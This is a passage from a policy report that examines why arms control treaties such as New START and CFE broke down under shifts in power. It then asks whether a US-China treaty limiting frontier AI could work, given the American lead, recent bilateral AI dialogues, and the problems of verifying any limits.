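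The American argument is that a limit designed for one large rival may be too low for two. If Russia and China attacked together, or if one of them attacked while the United States was fighting the other, American planners would want enough surviving warheads to deter both. A treaty with Russia alone prevents the United States from deploying more warheads while China can add as many as it likes.

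The strength of this argument depends on what the warheads are for. If the aim is to destroy an attacker's cities in retaliation, the existing submarine force can threaten two countries as well as one. The case for more warheads is stronger if the United States also wants to target both countries' missile silos, since China has built hundreds of new ones.

The United States, Russia and China cannot all protect themselves by having as many warheads as the other two combined. The United States and Russia could both do so only if China had none. If all three tried, their arms race would never end.

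The growth of China's arsenal is also a reason to keep limits on Russia's. The United States and Russia both have warheads in storage that they could put back on missiles, so lifting the limits to let the United States respond to China also lets Russia deploy more warheads. In the short run, the United States gave up a cap on Russia's larger arsenal for more freedom to respond to China's smaller one, and a one-year extension would have reduced that freedom only a little.

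Moscow has long replied that a wider treaty should include Britain and France, and that Russia will not persuade China to join. The Chinese Foreign Ministry says the United States and Russia hold 90 per cent of the world's nuclear weapons and should resume New START and make further deep cuts. Its spokesman has called China joining their talks "unrealistic and unreasonable" (To Vima's *China Calls US-Russia Nuclear Disarmament Talks Unrealistic*). Ambassador Shen Jian defends China's nuclear modernisation as self-defence and cites its promise never to use nuclear weapons first (*Remarks by China H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian*).

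China's position is self-serving, because its arsenal has roughly tripled since 2020, but China is describing a real obstacle. A three-way treaty with equal limits near the New START level would let China build far more weapons than it has. Unequal limits would require China to accept a permanently smaller force, much as Japan did in 1922, and nobody, including Billingslea, has said publicly what China would get in return. Billingslea did claim that the United States could win a new arms race and spend its rival "into oblivion".

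Kimball wants the United States and Russia to return to talks on a successor to New START while all five major nuclear powers freeze the size of their forces. The talks do not depend on China, but the freeze would be harder to achieve because it would hold China at about an eighth of the American or Russian total, which China has given no sign of accepting.

China's growth explains fairly well why the United States was reluctant to extend New START's limits, but not why inspections stopped. Russia ended them because of its war in Ukraine, three years before the treaty expired.

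### The meeting in Shenzhen

In May 2026 Trump said he had raised a three-way cap on warheads with President Xi Jinping and received "a very positive response" (AP, *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November for about 80 minutes, and nuclear weapons were on the agenda.

Their joint statement, published by Xinhua as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), has two sentences on nuclear weapons. The leaders repeated that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and said their countries would hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The statement contains no cap, sets no date, and does not mention reducing their own arsenals, although Trump spoke of doing so that day.

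The same three countries, with Britain and France, had already used the words about nuclear war in The White House's *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races* (2022). Kimball notes that the five had also said they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons, which the new text omits. Kimball adds that they have held regular nuclear talks since 2010 without agreeing on any limits. China had called three-way disarmament talks unrealistic, but in Shenzhen it agreed to a three-way dialogue limited to risks.

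### Has either side exceeded the old limits?

There is no public evidence that the United States or Russia has deployed more than 1,550 warheads since February 2026, but outsiders could easily miss it if either had. In early 2025, while New START was still formally in force, the State Department said Russia might have slightly exceeded the limit for parts of 2024, but without inspections the department could not be sure.

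Lewis and Stein expect the first American increases to be at sea. The navy could load more warheads onto a submarine's missiles in port without the Russians knowing. To comply with the treaty, the navy had disabled four of the 24 missile tubes on each submarine, but Lewis believes it can reverse this. Reopening the tubes on all 14 submarines would make room for 56 more missiles.

In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's envoy to the United Nations in Geneva, said that the United States was not yet talking about raising its number of warheads, but had confirmed it was ready to return stored warheads to service and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026) is the Russian state media report of his remarks.

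The United States and Russia may no longer agree on which weapons New START covered. Lewis thinks Russia broke the treaty by stationing Oreshnik missiles in Belarus, because it banned basing long-range weapons abroad. Russia calls Oreshnik an intermediate-range missile, which would put it outside New START. The treaty's commission could have debated the definition, but it last met in 2021.

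## Do these cases show that power shifts destroy treaties?

A power shift between the signatories was the main cause of only one of the six collapses described so far, the end of the ABM Treaty. An expected shift contributed to Japan's exit from the Washington treaty, but shifts hardly mattered to the end of Open Skies. In the INF and New START cases, the power that grew was China, which had signed neither treaty. A seventh case, the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), comes closest to the common picture of a treaty whose fixed limits became outdated as circumstances changed.

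| Treaty | Who broke or left it | That state's position | Manner of exit | Outside states | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versailles | Germany | Weaker than France until 1935, with greater potential | Secret, then open | Soviet Union hosted forbidden work | Years, from inspectors and spies | Mass rearmament, then war |
| Washington | Japan | Far behind in industry; expected its naval ratio to fall | Lawful | China, as the object of the quarrel | Two years | A naval race that Japan lost |
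| ABM | United States | Ahead and rising | Lawful | North Korea, Iraq, Iran | Six months, after years of debate | Nuclear cuts; new Russian weapons from 2018 |
| INF | Russia cheated, United States left | United States ahead of Russia, losing ground to China | Secret, then lawful | China; Russia's southern neighbours | Years for the cheating, six months for the exit | New missiles in Europe and Asia |
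| Open Skies | United States, then Russia | United States ahead in satellites | Lawful | None of importance | Six months | Other members continue |
| New START | Russia suspended, then the treaty expired | Nuclear balance with the United States steady | Disputed suspension, lawful expiry | Ukraine, China | Little for the suspension, years for the expiry | No known breach of the old limits |
| CFE | Russia | Recovering, but well behind NATO | Disputed suspension, later lawful exit | Countries joining NATO | Months | Others kept the limits until 2023 |

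Powell's theory describes a state that is losing its lead over another signatory. None of the departing states was in that position. The United States was losing ground to a country that had not signed the treaties. In 1933, France was losing its lead over Germany, as in Powell's theory, but it did not act.

### The CFE Treaty

In November 1990 NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, agreed to equal limits on their forces between the Atlantic and the Urals. Each side could keep 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 other armoured vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters. The limits were meant to make a surprise attack impossible. The Warsaw Pact had more of most of these weapons, so it had to give up far more of them.

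The Warsaw Pact dissolved in July 1991, before the treaty came into force. By 2004 every non-Soviet country that had stayed in the pact to the end had joined NATO, as had Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which the treaty did not cover. Limits meant to keep the two blocs equal now favoured NATO because countries had joined it, not because of an arms buildup.

The parties did try to adapt the treaty, signing a revised version in 1999 that replaced the limits on blocs with limits on each country. Russia ratified it, but NATO members refused to do so until Russia withdrew the troops it had promised to remove from Georgia and Moldova, and the revised treaty never came into force. In December 2007 Russia suspended the original treaty, which, as CSBA notes, had no provision for suspension. CSBA concedes that Russia's complaints had some basis, but thinks Russia cared more about having a grievance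 than about settling it. Russia withdrew from the treaty in November 2023, and NATO's members then suspended it.

The shift in power made it necessary to revise the treaty, and the parties all agreed on new terms. A dispute over Russian troops in two small countries then kept those terms from taking effect.

Lippert (2024), in *How conventional arms control failures caused the Russo-Ukraine War*, gives the military balance more weight. He argues that Russia saw NATO pulling ahead, tried to restrain it through new or revised agreements, and invaded Ukraine after those efforts failed. ECFR's *Under the gun* argues almost the reverse, that Russia will not take arms control seriously while it has a military advantage on its western border. Both accounts have some factual support, because NATO was stronger overall while Russia was stronger near its own borders. But Russia's last proposals, in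 December 2021, would have restricted NATO much more than Russia, so their rejection is weak evidence that a reasonable agreement could have prevented the war.

It is debatable whether the CFE Treaty failed. Lippert (2025) points out in the doctoral dissertation *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe* that states carried out the treaty for at least 30 years and that neither bloc ever launched the surprise attack it was meant to prevent. The 30-year count is generous, because Russia, the member that most worried the others, stopped taking part after about 15.

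### Which explanation does best?

Power shifts gave at least one party a motive to leave a treaty or let it lapse in five of the seven cases, if the growth of outside states counts as a power shift. The exceptions are Versailles, where the shift came mainly after enforcement had stopped, and Open Skies. But in most of the five, the motive had existed for years before anyone acted on it.

Domestic politics explains the timing of exits better than power shifts do. The Fleet Faction prevailed within the Japanese navy and Bolton joined the Trump administration shortly before their countries left treaties, while the balance of power had changed little. A change of leaders can also decide whether a government tries to amend a treaty or leaves it, as it did with the ABM Treaty, but it explains less well why both American parties had come to dislike that treaty's limits.

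Violations explain less about why these treaties collapsed than official statements suggest. Russia's cheating made it easier for the United States to leave the INF Treaty, but the cheating also has to be explained. Germany and Russia, the states that cheated, both wanted to escape the limits long before the other parties gave up on them. No state left the Washington or ABM treaties because another party had cheated.

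Political quarrels about other matters were the main reason that inspections under New START ended and the revised CFE Treaty was blocked. *To Arms Control or Not* (2010) helps explain why. It compares the American–Soviet nuclear race, in which the rivals negotiated for decades, with a nineteenth-century naval race between Britain and France, in which they never negotiated limits. Of three possible causes, the only one that explained much of the difference was that the superpowers' arms race was closely tied to their wider diplomatic relationship, while the naval race was not. The study is about how talks begin, but if governments negotiate about weapons to manage a wider relationship, they may also stop negotiating when that relationship breaks down, even if the weapons have not changed.

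Obsolescence is hard to separate from a power shift, because limits often become obsolete when the balance they were based on disappears. But obsolescence alone gives a state little reason to leave a treaty in a damaging way. In September 1990, Finland declared the military limits in its 1947 peace treaty void, and no arms race or war followed. The ABM Treaty's limits were a bigger problem for the United States because they were outdated and also blocked something it wanted to build.

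The most important addition to the basic theory is the growing power of states outside the treaty. CSBA's list of causes for the decline of American–Russian arms control after 1998 includes the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles to more countries, worsening relations, Russian violations and China's missile build-up. None of these four is a change in Russia's strength relative to America's. When the growing power is outside the treaty, the members cannot solve the problem by making concessions to each other, and each could want to leave even if it agreed that the other had complied fully.

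### What collapses alone cannot show

This report covers these seven treaties because they broke down or lost important members. They can show how a power shift contributes to a collapse, but not how often treaties survive such a shift. Suppose 80 out of 100 treaties experience a large power shift, and eight of those 80 collapse, along with two of the other 20. Eight of the ten collapses would then have followed a shift, even though the risk of collapse was one in ten with or without a shift.

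Selection can also hide a real effect of power shifts. Governments that foresee a large shift may never sign a treaty. Most existing treaties would then be between rivals who expected a fairly steady balance, which would make arms control look more durable than it is.

Lippert thinks scholars overlook successful agreements because nothing dramatic happens to them. Few people discuss the 1920 treaty that keeps Spitsbergen, an Arctic archipelago, demilitarised, or the 1921 convention that does the same for the Åland Islands in the Baltic. States militarised both places during the Second World War, which the treaties allowed, and demilitarised them again afterwards.

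The best test would track the military balance between rivals for several years before and after they signed each agreement, and compare the agreements that lasted with those that did not. Lippert proposes such a study as future work. Researchers have so far used statistics to study related questions.

### Evidence from broken alliances

The strongest quantitative evidence comes from military alliances. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun, 2006) examined 304 bilateral alliances formed from 1816 to 1989. Members violated or abandoned 105 and renegotiated 75. Another 47 ended as planned, 33 ended because a member lost its independence, and the rest were still in force or had been replaced by similar alliances when the data ended.

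Leeds and Savun measured each alliance member's share of the world's military and industrial resources, and counted a power shift when either member's share had changed by more than 10 per cent since signing. A rise from 5 to 5.6 per cent would qualify. After such a shift, the risk that the alliance would end early was 88 per cent higher. A risk of 5 per cent a year, for example, would rise to about 9 per cent. The result held for thresholds from 5 to 30 per cent.

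The effect was larger for violation alone, with the risk about two and a half times as high after a power shift. Power shifts had no clear effect on renegotiation, which is the most troubling result for anyone who hopes states will simply revise their agreements as power changes.

A substantial change in a member's political institutions also raised the risk of an early end, by 53 per cent. A new alliance with an outside state more than tripled that risk, though Leeds and Savun warn that some states look for new partners because they already want to leave the old ones. Alliances with a fixed term were much more likely to end in renegotiation but no more likely to end in violation. Alliances that included cooperation on other issues, such as trade, had a 62 per cent lower risk of violation. *Terminating Alliances* (2007), the published version of the study, reports the same general pattern.

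These findings apply only partly to arms control, because an alliance joins friends against someone else, while arms control limits rivals. A state has a reason to drop an ally that grows weaker, because the ally becomes less useful. A rival that grows weaker becomes less dangerous, which may be a reason either to keep the treaty or to stop bothering with it. Leeds and Savun also grouped rising and declining members together, and compared each with the whole world instead of with its partner. Their study therefore supports the broad claim that agreements become fragile when power changes, but it cannot show whether rising or declining states are more likely to break them.

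*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* covers alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. In non-democracies, a change in the groups that support the leader was associated with breaking alliances early, but in democracies it was not. Japan's exit from the Washington treaty fits this pattern. The United States does not, since new presidents or their new advisers took it out of three arms treaties in less than twenty years. Perhaps democracies keep promises to allies more reliably than promises to rivals, or perhaps clauses that allow lawful withdrawal make leaving seem respectable.

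### Evidence from European arms agreements

Lippert (2024), in *Conventional Arms Control Agreements in Europe*, studied 22 agreements made since the First World War and judged 13 successful, five partly successful and four failures. Lippert based these judgements largely on how long an agreement lasted and whether its members went to war over the issue it covered. Lippert then looked for combinations of conditions associated with success or failure, a method that suits small numbers of cases.

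Agreements had poor results when great-power rivals limited their whole national forces, demilitarised no particular area, and gave no outside body much authority to run the agreement. The London naval treaties of the 1930s, the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, the INF Treaty and the CFE Treaty all had these features. Lippert scores the INF and CFE treaties as partial successes and the naval agreements as failures.

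Eight of the 22 agreements placed national limits on forces where great powers were rivals. Only two of them, the settlements after the Second World War and the 1990 treaty on German reunification, were full successes, and both dealt largely with defeated countries. None of the five peacetime bargains, including the Washington treaty, was a full success. The other successes in the data were mostly narrower agreements, such as buffer zones, ceasefires and demilitarised islands. The overall success rate of 13 in 22 is therefore weak evidence about the prospects of a broad limit between great powers.

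Lippert did not test whether changes in power cause agreements to fail. The method also cannot explain why the agreements on Kosovo and Georgia succeeded while the one on eastern Ukraine failed, because all three had identical conditions in the data.

Lippert and Jordan Becker studied whether agreements preserve or change the balance of power that exists when states sign them, in work that became a chapter of the dissertation. Lippert reports that of 29 European agreements from 1919 to 2015, 22 preserved the balance, seven changed it in the weaker side's favour, and none reversed it. In three of the seven, the Washington, INF and CFE treaties, the stronger side accepted equality in the weapons covered.

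Most agreements, then, reflect who was stronger when they were signed. This supports the idea that later shifts in power put pressure on them, because each shift moves the actual balance away from the one written into the agreement. The study did not examine how long agreements last. The Washington, INF and CFE treaties all eventually collapsed, so a generous concession at the start does not guarantee that a treaty will last.

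### Treaties that survived a shift

The START I treaty survived an extreme change in power. The United States and the Soviet Union signed it in July 1991, limiting each side to 1,600 missiles and bombers and, under the treaty's counting rules, 6,000 long-range nuclear warheads. The Soviet Union dissolved five months later, before either side had ratified the treaty, and the Soviet weapons it covered were left in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan.

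Russia promised to keep all Soviet international agreements, as Leeds and Savun note, whereas the revolutionary government of 1917 had renounced Russia's alliances. But Russia could not commit Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. In May 1992 all four countries signed a protocol with the United States that made them parties to START I, and the other three promised to give up nuclear weapons. Ukraine, with about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, held out for compensation and security promises. In December 1994 Russia, the United States and Britain promised in the Budapest Memorandum to respect Ukraine's borders, and START I came into force the same day. The parties completed the cuts on time in 2001, and the treaty expired as planned in 2009.

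The treaty had to be adapted, since an agreement with only one Soviet successor would have left thousands of warheads outside the limits. But the parties changed only the membership and left the main limits alone. They could do this because the shift in power had made leaving the treaty less attractive to both main parties. Russia could not afford an arms race, and the United States wanted the warheads gathered in one country under inspection. Much of the later harm fell on Ukraine. Once it had given up the warheads, it had little means of holding Russia to the promise about Ukraine's borders, and Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

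In a rarer case, Turkey had grown stronger, asked for better terms on the Turkish Straits and got them. The Lausanne agreements of 1923 demilitarised the Straits, which connect the Mediterranean to the Black Sea. In April 1936, a month after German troops entered the Rhineland, Turkey asked to fortify them again, citing new threats in the region. The Montreux Convention gave it that right in July and set rules for foreign warships that Turkey is still enforcing during the war in Ukraine. Turkey's request was limited and Britain wanted its friendship, whereas Japan had asked for equality with the two strongest navies in the world while it was conquering parts of China.

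The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 has lasted longer than any of the Cold War missile treaties, and no member has left it, although any member can with one year's notice. Its main arms limit is a ban on putting nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit or on the Moon. The superpowers gave up little by accepting the ban, because a missile on the ground or in a submarine was cheaper and easier to control than a bomb in orbit. The treaty still allows states to fire nuclear missiles through space, build weapons that destroy satellites, and put non-nuclear weapons in orbit, so the space-based interceptors planned for Golden Dome would be legal.

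The long life of the ban on placing nuclear weapons in orbit is poor evidence that treaties can withstand a shift in power, because until recently nobody with the power to break the ban had much to gain from doing so. When the Soviet Union tested a system in the 1960s that would send a warhead into orbit and bring it down before it completed a full circuit, the United States chose not to call it a violation. In 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites, and Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution that would have reaffirmed the ban, so a harder test may be coming.

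The NPT requires much more of its members, all but five of which must do without nuclear weapons and accept inspections. Since it came into force in 1970, West Germany and Japan have become rich enough to build large arsenals, the Soviet Union has dissolved, and China has grown from a poor country into a great power. Yet in the treaty's first 55 years, only North Korea announced that it was leaving.

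The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted partly because its members adapted it. Its original term was 25 years, and in 1995 they extended it indefinitely. After Iraq was found in 1991 to have hidden a weapons programme from inspectors, the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks compliance, drew up a stronger inspection agreement that members could choose to sign. American protection also gave Germany and Japan an alternative to building their own bombs, and every member benefits when its neighbours stay non-nuclear.

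But the NPT requires little of the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers. They must not help others get nuclear weapons, which they seldom want to do, and they must negotiate in good faith about disarmament, with no deadline. A shift in power among those five gives none of them much reason to leave. The countries that would have had to give up the most by joining mostly stayed out. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, so India and Pakistan did not break the treaty when they tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

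## What would a decisive lead in AI change?

Most treaties that survived a shift in power required little of the countries that gained from it. A treaty to limit frontier AI would require the most of the leading country, which in late 2026 is the United States. This year the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold talks on AI and set up a communication channel for AI incidents, but neither has accepted a binding limit on development. A leader that expects to stay ahead has little reason to accept one. The prospects for a treaty therefore depend largely on how large the American lead is and how long each government thinks it will last.

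### How far ahead is the United States?

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of AI ability. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the top model on the index was always American, and Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. The gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reached a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind. The best American model scored 1,260 and DeepSeek 800 on a scale where each 200 points triples the odds of solving a given task, so the American model's odds were about twelve times as high. DeepSeek's own tests implied a gap of only two months. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, but it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of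 the tests were not public.

In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at one kind of web programming. But British and American government testing, described in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), found it well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire took this to mean a lag of about six months. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated the overall gap at three to five months. The model may not have been a sudden leap, since *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* reported that its preliminary score on Epoch's index fell exactly on the existing trend line for Chinese models.

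Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look tiny. Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance* (2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 2.7 per cent, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at about 3 per cent in October. Scores bunch together on tests where the best models get nearly full marks. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek scored 97 per cent on a mathematics exam and the best American model scored 100. On a private software test, the scores were 44 and 78 per cent.

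Most of the estimates given in months fall between three and nine. They cover only released models, so unreleased models could make the true gap larger or smaller.

American companies also have far more compute. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on it in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu combined. American export controls help maintain this advantage. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying the best chip China can buy under licence is the H200, from Nvidia's second tier. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened the controls again and extended them to foreign data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Chinese companies have ordered few H200s while China develops its own chips,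 which Bessent thinks are probably many years behind. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned that such pressures could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

### What have the two governments agreed?

At a summit in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi agreed to start a new round of talks on AI safety. In September, in Washington, they established a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and Beijing calls it the AI Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel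 or what each side would have to tell the other. On 11 November Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

After the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), a Chinese state account, reports that Xi asked for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention an agreement about military decisions. Even on Bessent's account, the promise covers only how armed forces use AI, so either country could keep it while training models as powerful as it liked. An outsider could also hardly tell whether a human had really made a particular decision.

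None of these agreements limits AI development or lets one country inspect the other's data centres. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips remain unresolved. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and their trade truce runs until 10 January 2027.

### Could a small lead become decisive?

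A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for a state to secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep doing so. A seven-month head start falls far short of that, but some people in the field expect such a head start to become decisive once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls this view the dominance doctrine and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on turning a temporary lead into a "durable advantage". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI starts to improve itself quickly.

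Suppose that AI makes research five times faster once it reaches a certain level, and that the leader gets there seven months before its rival. In those seven months, the leader makes progress that would have taken 35 months at the old pace. The rival makes seven months' worth, which is just enough to reach the level where its own research speeds up. The gap in ability has grown fivefold, but the rival is still seven months behind on the calendar because it will reach each new level seven months after the leader did. A measure like Epoch's, which expresses the lead in months, might not show the change at all.

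In this example the gap stops growing once the rival's research also speeds up. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect the gap to keep growing, because each improvement would speed up the next. The leader might also gain more from automated research if it had more chips. Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Kimi K3's place on the old trend line is not evidence of such a lead so far, but the prediction was about later models.

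A lead in AI is decisive only if it also produces a military advantage. Amadori and colleagues list the possibilities supporters of the doctrine have in mind, including cyberattacks that disable a rival's nuclear forces, huge drone swarms and much better missile defences. Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile.

A lead in AI might not be decisive, mainly because a rival could still retaliate with its surviving nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest point out that the leading state would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, which would require several difficult technical advances at once. They cite a forthcoming study by Coates, who considers this unlikely. If American attacks and defences stopped 99 per cent of China's roughly 600 warheads, about six would still arrive.

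Deployment also takes time. German engineers had tested modern tanks in the Soviet Union by 1933, but Germany still needed years of open mass production to build an army around them. The second stage of Golden Dome is not due until 2035. AI might shorten such projects a great deal, but someone would still have to build and test the hardware. In Stanford figures that Caixin Global reported in April, robots succeeded at only 12 per cent of real-world tasks. Amadori and colleagues describe a "replacement doctrine" whose supporters expect AI to take over much human work without giving any country the means to defeat all the others.

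Rivals may also catch up by copying. In May Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that the British government's AI Security Institute found the gap in cyber skills had narrowed this year. But a government that thought it had a decisive system would probably stop its developer from selling access to it, which could slow copying.

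A large and sudden gap in AI ability therefore seems more plausible than safe military dominance within a few months. But a rival government may not want to assume that such a gap won't lead to dominance. Patell and Guest argue that fear of a decisive advantage could drive states to extreme measures even if no such advantage is possible.

### How would a lead change what each side wants?

A leader confident of staying ahead gains little from limits. The United States was in this position in December 2001, when it gave notice that it would leave the ABM Treaty. No other country could then afford to attempt a nationwide missile defence. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the same reasoning to AI. If a large enough lead brings a lasting advantage, the leader has no reason to join even a mutual monitoring scheme, because the warning the scheme gives would help its rival catch up. Bessent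 said in November that American labs need to keep their lead because it is the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

A country that has fallen behind may want a treaty that slows the leader, and may then cheat on it. Russia broke the INF Treaty by secretly developing the 9M729 missile while the treaty still bound the United States. A country behind in AI would have a similar motive to train a forbidden model in secret. The motive would be stronger if it believed that the first country to automate AI research would win everything.

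A rival might instead threaten to attack or sabotage the leader's AI programme before the lead became decisive. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in 1941 partly because American shipbuilding was about to end its naval advantage. Researchers disagree about how likely an attack over AI would be. Patell and Guest place Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, among those who think it most likely, and Burdette and colleagues among those who think it least likely. Patell and Guest add that a rival has less reason to attack if it doubts that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States will get one, or that the United States would use one against it. A rival may also wait if it expects to catch up later.

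Uncertainty about who will lead can make both sides willing to sign a treaty. In 1972 neither superpower could be sure of winning a race in missile defences, because the American programme had barely survived in the Senate and the Soviet Union had scaled back its own. They agreed to ban nationwide defences, and the ban lasted until the United States was confident enough to want to end it.

Uncertainty about who would win an AI race helps a treaty only if neither country is too confident of winning. Suppose that winning is worth 100 to either country and losing is worth nothing, that racing reduces each country's payoff by 10, and that a treaty would give each of them 50. A country then prefers the treaty if it thinks its chance of winning is below 60 per cent. If both think the race is even, each expects only 40 from racing, so both sign. If the United States is 90 per cent sure of winning,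 it expects 80 and refuses. If each is 65 per cent sure that it will win, both refuse, although they cannot both be right. Something like this happened in 1934, when Japanese and American officials were equally confident that the other side would give way over naval ratios.

Even a country confident of winning the race could accept an unequal treaty. If both countries agreed that the United States had a 90 per cent chance of winning, a split of 85 to 15 would leave each better off than racing. But China would have to accept that estimate of its chances, and believe that the United States would still keep to its share after gaining the power to take everything. Aschenbrenner suggests offering China a deal once it is clear that the United States will win, but China would then have the least reason to believe an American promise.

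### Where does the comparison with older weapons fail?

AI changes much faster than the weapons in the old treaties. The Washington treaty required two years' notice to withdraw, which suited battleships because they took even longer to build. Companies now release new frontier models every few months. A country with a seven-month lead that waited out two years' notice would see its rival go through several generations of models. The difference in speed is smaller for any hardware a state needs to turn better software into military power.

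Governments could scrap battleships in 1922 because they owned them. Private companies develop most frontier AI, so the parties to an AI treaty would have to control companies that make money from the technology. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American frontier developers and dozens of strong Chinese ones, so a limit on only the best-known Chinese companies might do little.

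Patell and Guest think the difference between companies and states matters less than it seems, because governments buy what the companies make. The Pentagon has awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They also cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the world's best Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as part of American state power. Governments have also used private companies to evade arms limits, as Germany did with Krupp and Junkers in the 1920s.

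Software is also far easier to copy than a warship. Moonshot posted Kimi K3's files online in late July, and no treaty could now recall every copy. With 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), the model still needs expensive chips to run, so inspectors could look for large data centres even when they could not find the files. Developers can also copy some of a model's abilities without its files through distillation, which means training their own model on its answers. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* says distillation was clearly part of how Moonshot built Kimi K3, though far from all of it.

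The value of AI is only partly military. Limiting it would cost governments money, unlike the naval limits of 1922, which saved them money. Caixin Global's summary of the Stanford report puts AI investment at about $582 billion and the gains in workers' productivity at 14 to 50 per cent. A government that signed would give up some of this growth, and companies would lobby against the treaty. But civilian benefits such as new medicines do not make a rival weaker, so countries could share them more easily than military power.

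AI may also endanger the country that builds it. Amadori and colleagues describe an "extinction doctrine", whose supporters expect developers to lose control of AI systems that are much more capable than people. If those supporters are right, winning the race would be a disaster for the winner too. The leader would then have a selfish reason to accept limits, whereas navies in 1922 had no comparable reason to fear their own ships.

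Daley calls the analogy with arms control "methodological, not strategic". Negotiators can learn about inspection and secrecy from the older treaties, but some of the nuclear treaties relied on both sides accepting that they were vulnerable to each other. An AI race that might end in a lasting monopoly may offer no such basis for restraint. This depends on whether a monopoly is possible. If nuclear weapons would still protect the loser, both sides remain vulnerable and the older treaties are more relevant.

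### Should the United States sign a treaty?

Shortly before the Beijing summit in May, R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* argued for talking to China without signing any agreement. The institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, draws on two treaties. In its account, Japan left the Washington naval treaty in 1934 and began building without restriction, after the other navies had spent years planning around the treaty's limits. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. R Street thinks AI agreements would be prone to both problems, because a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what it can do, and research that obeys a treaty looks the same as research that breaks it.

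The naval case gives this argument little support. Japan remained bound by the treaty until the end of 1936 and then lost the naval race that followed, and Congress limited American shipbuilding more than the treaty did. Leaving its Pacific bases unfortified did hurt the United States, but that is a much narrower complaint.

The Biological Weapons Convention is a better warning, because it provided for no routine inspections. The United States gave up little by joining, since President Nixon had already renounced biological weapons in 1969. With AI, the United States would give up something it wants to build, so undetected cheating would do more damage. This is a strong argument against an unverified AI treaty, but not against every AI treaty. Daley notes that data centres and their power supplies are visible, and that an agreement could require data centres to keep records of how their chips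 are used. A ban on very large training runs would therefore be easier to check than a ban on germs in a laboratory, though it could miss systems trained with better methods that need less compute.

R Street does support hotlines, voluntary norms and regular dialogue, and the agreements of September and November come close to what it recommended. It also wanted technical experts to lead the talks, and complained that the Treasury led the American side. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials believe such talks can reveal China's progress and weaknesses. That prospect may make China reluctant to be open, for the reasons Coe and Vaynman give.

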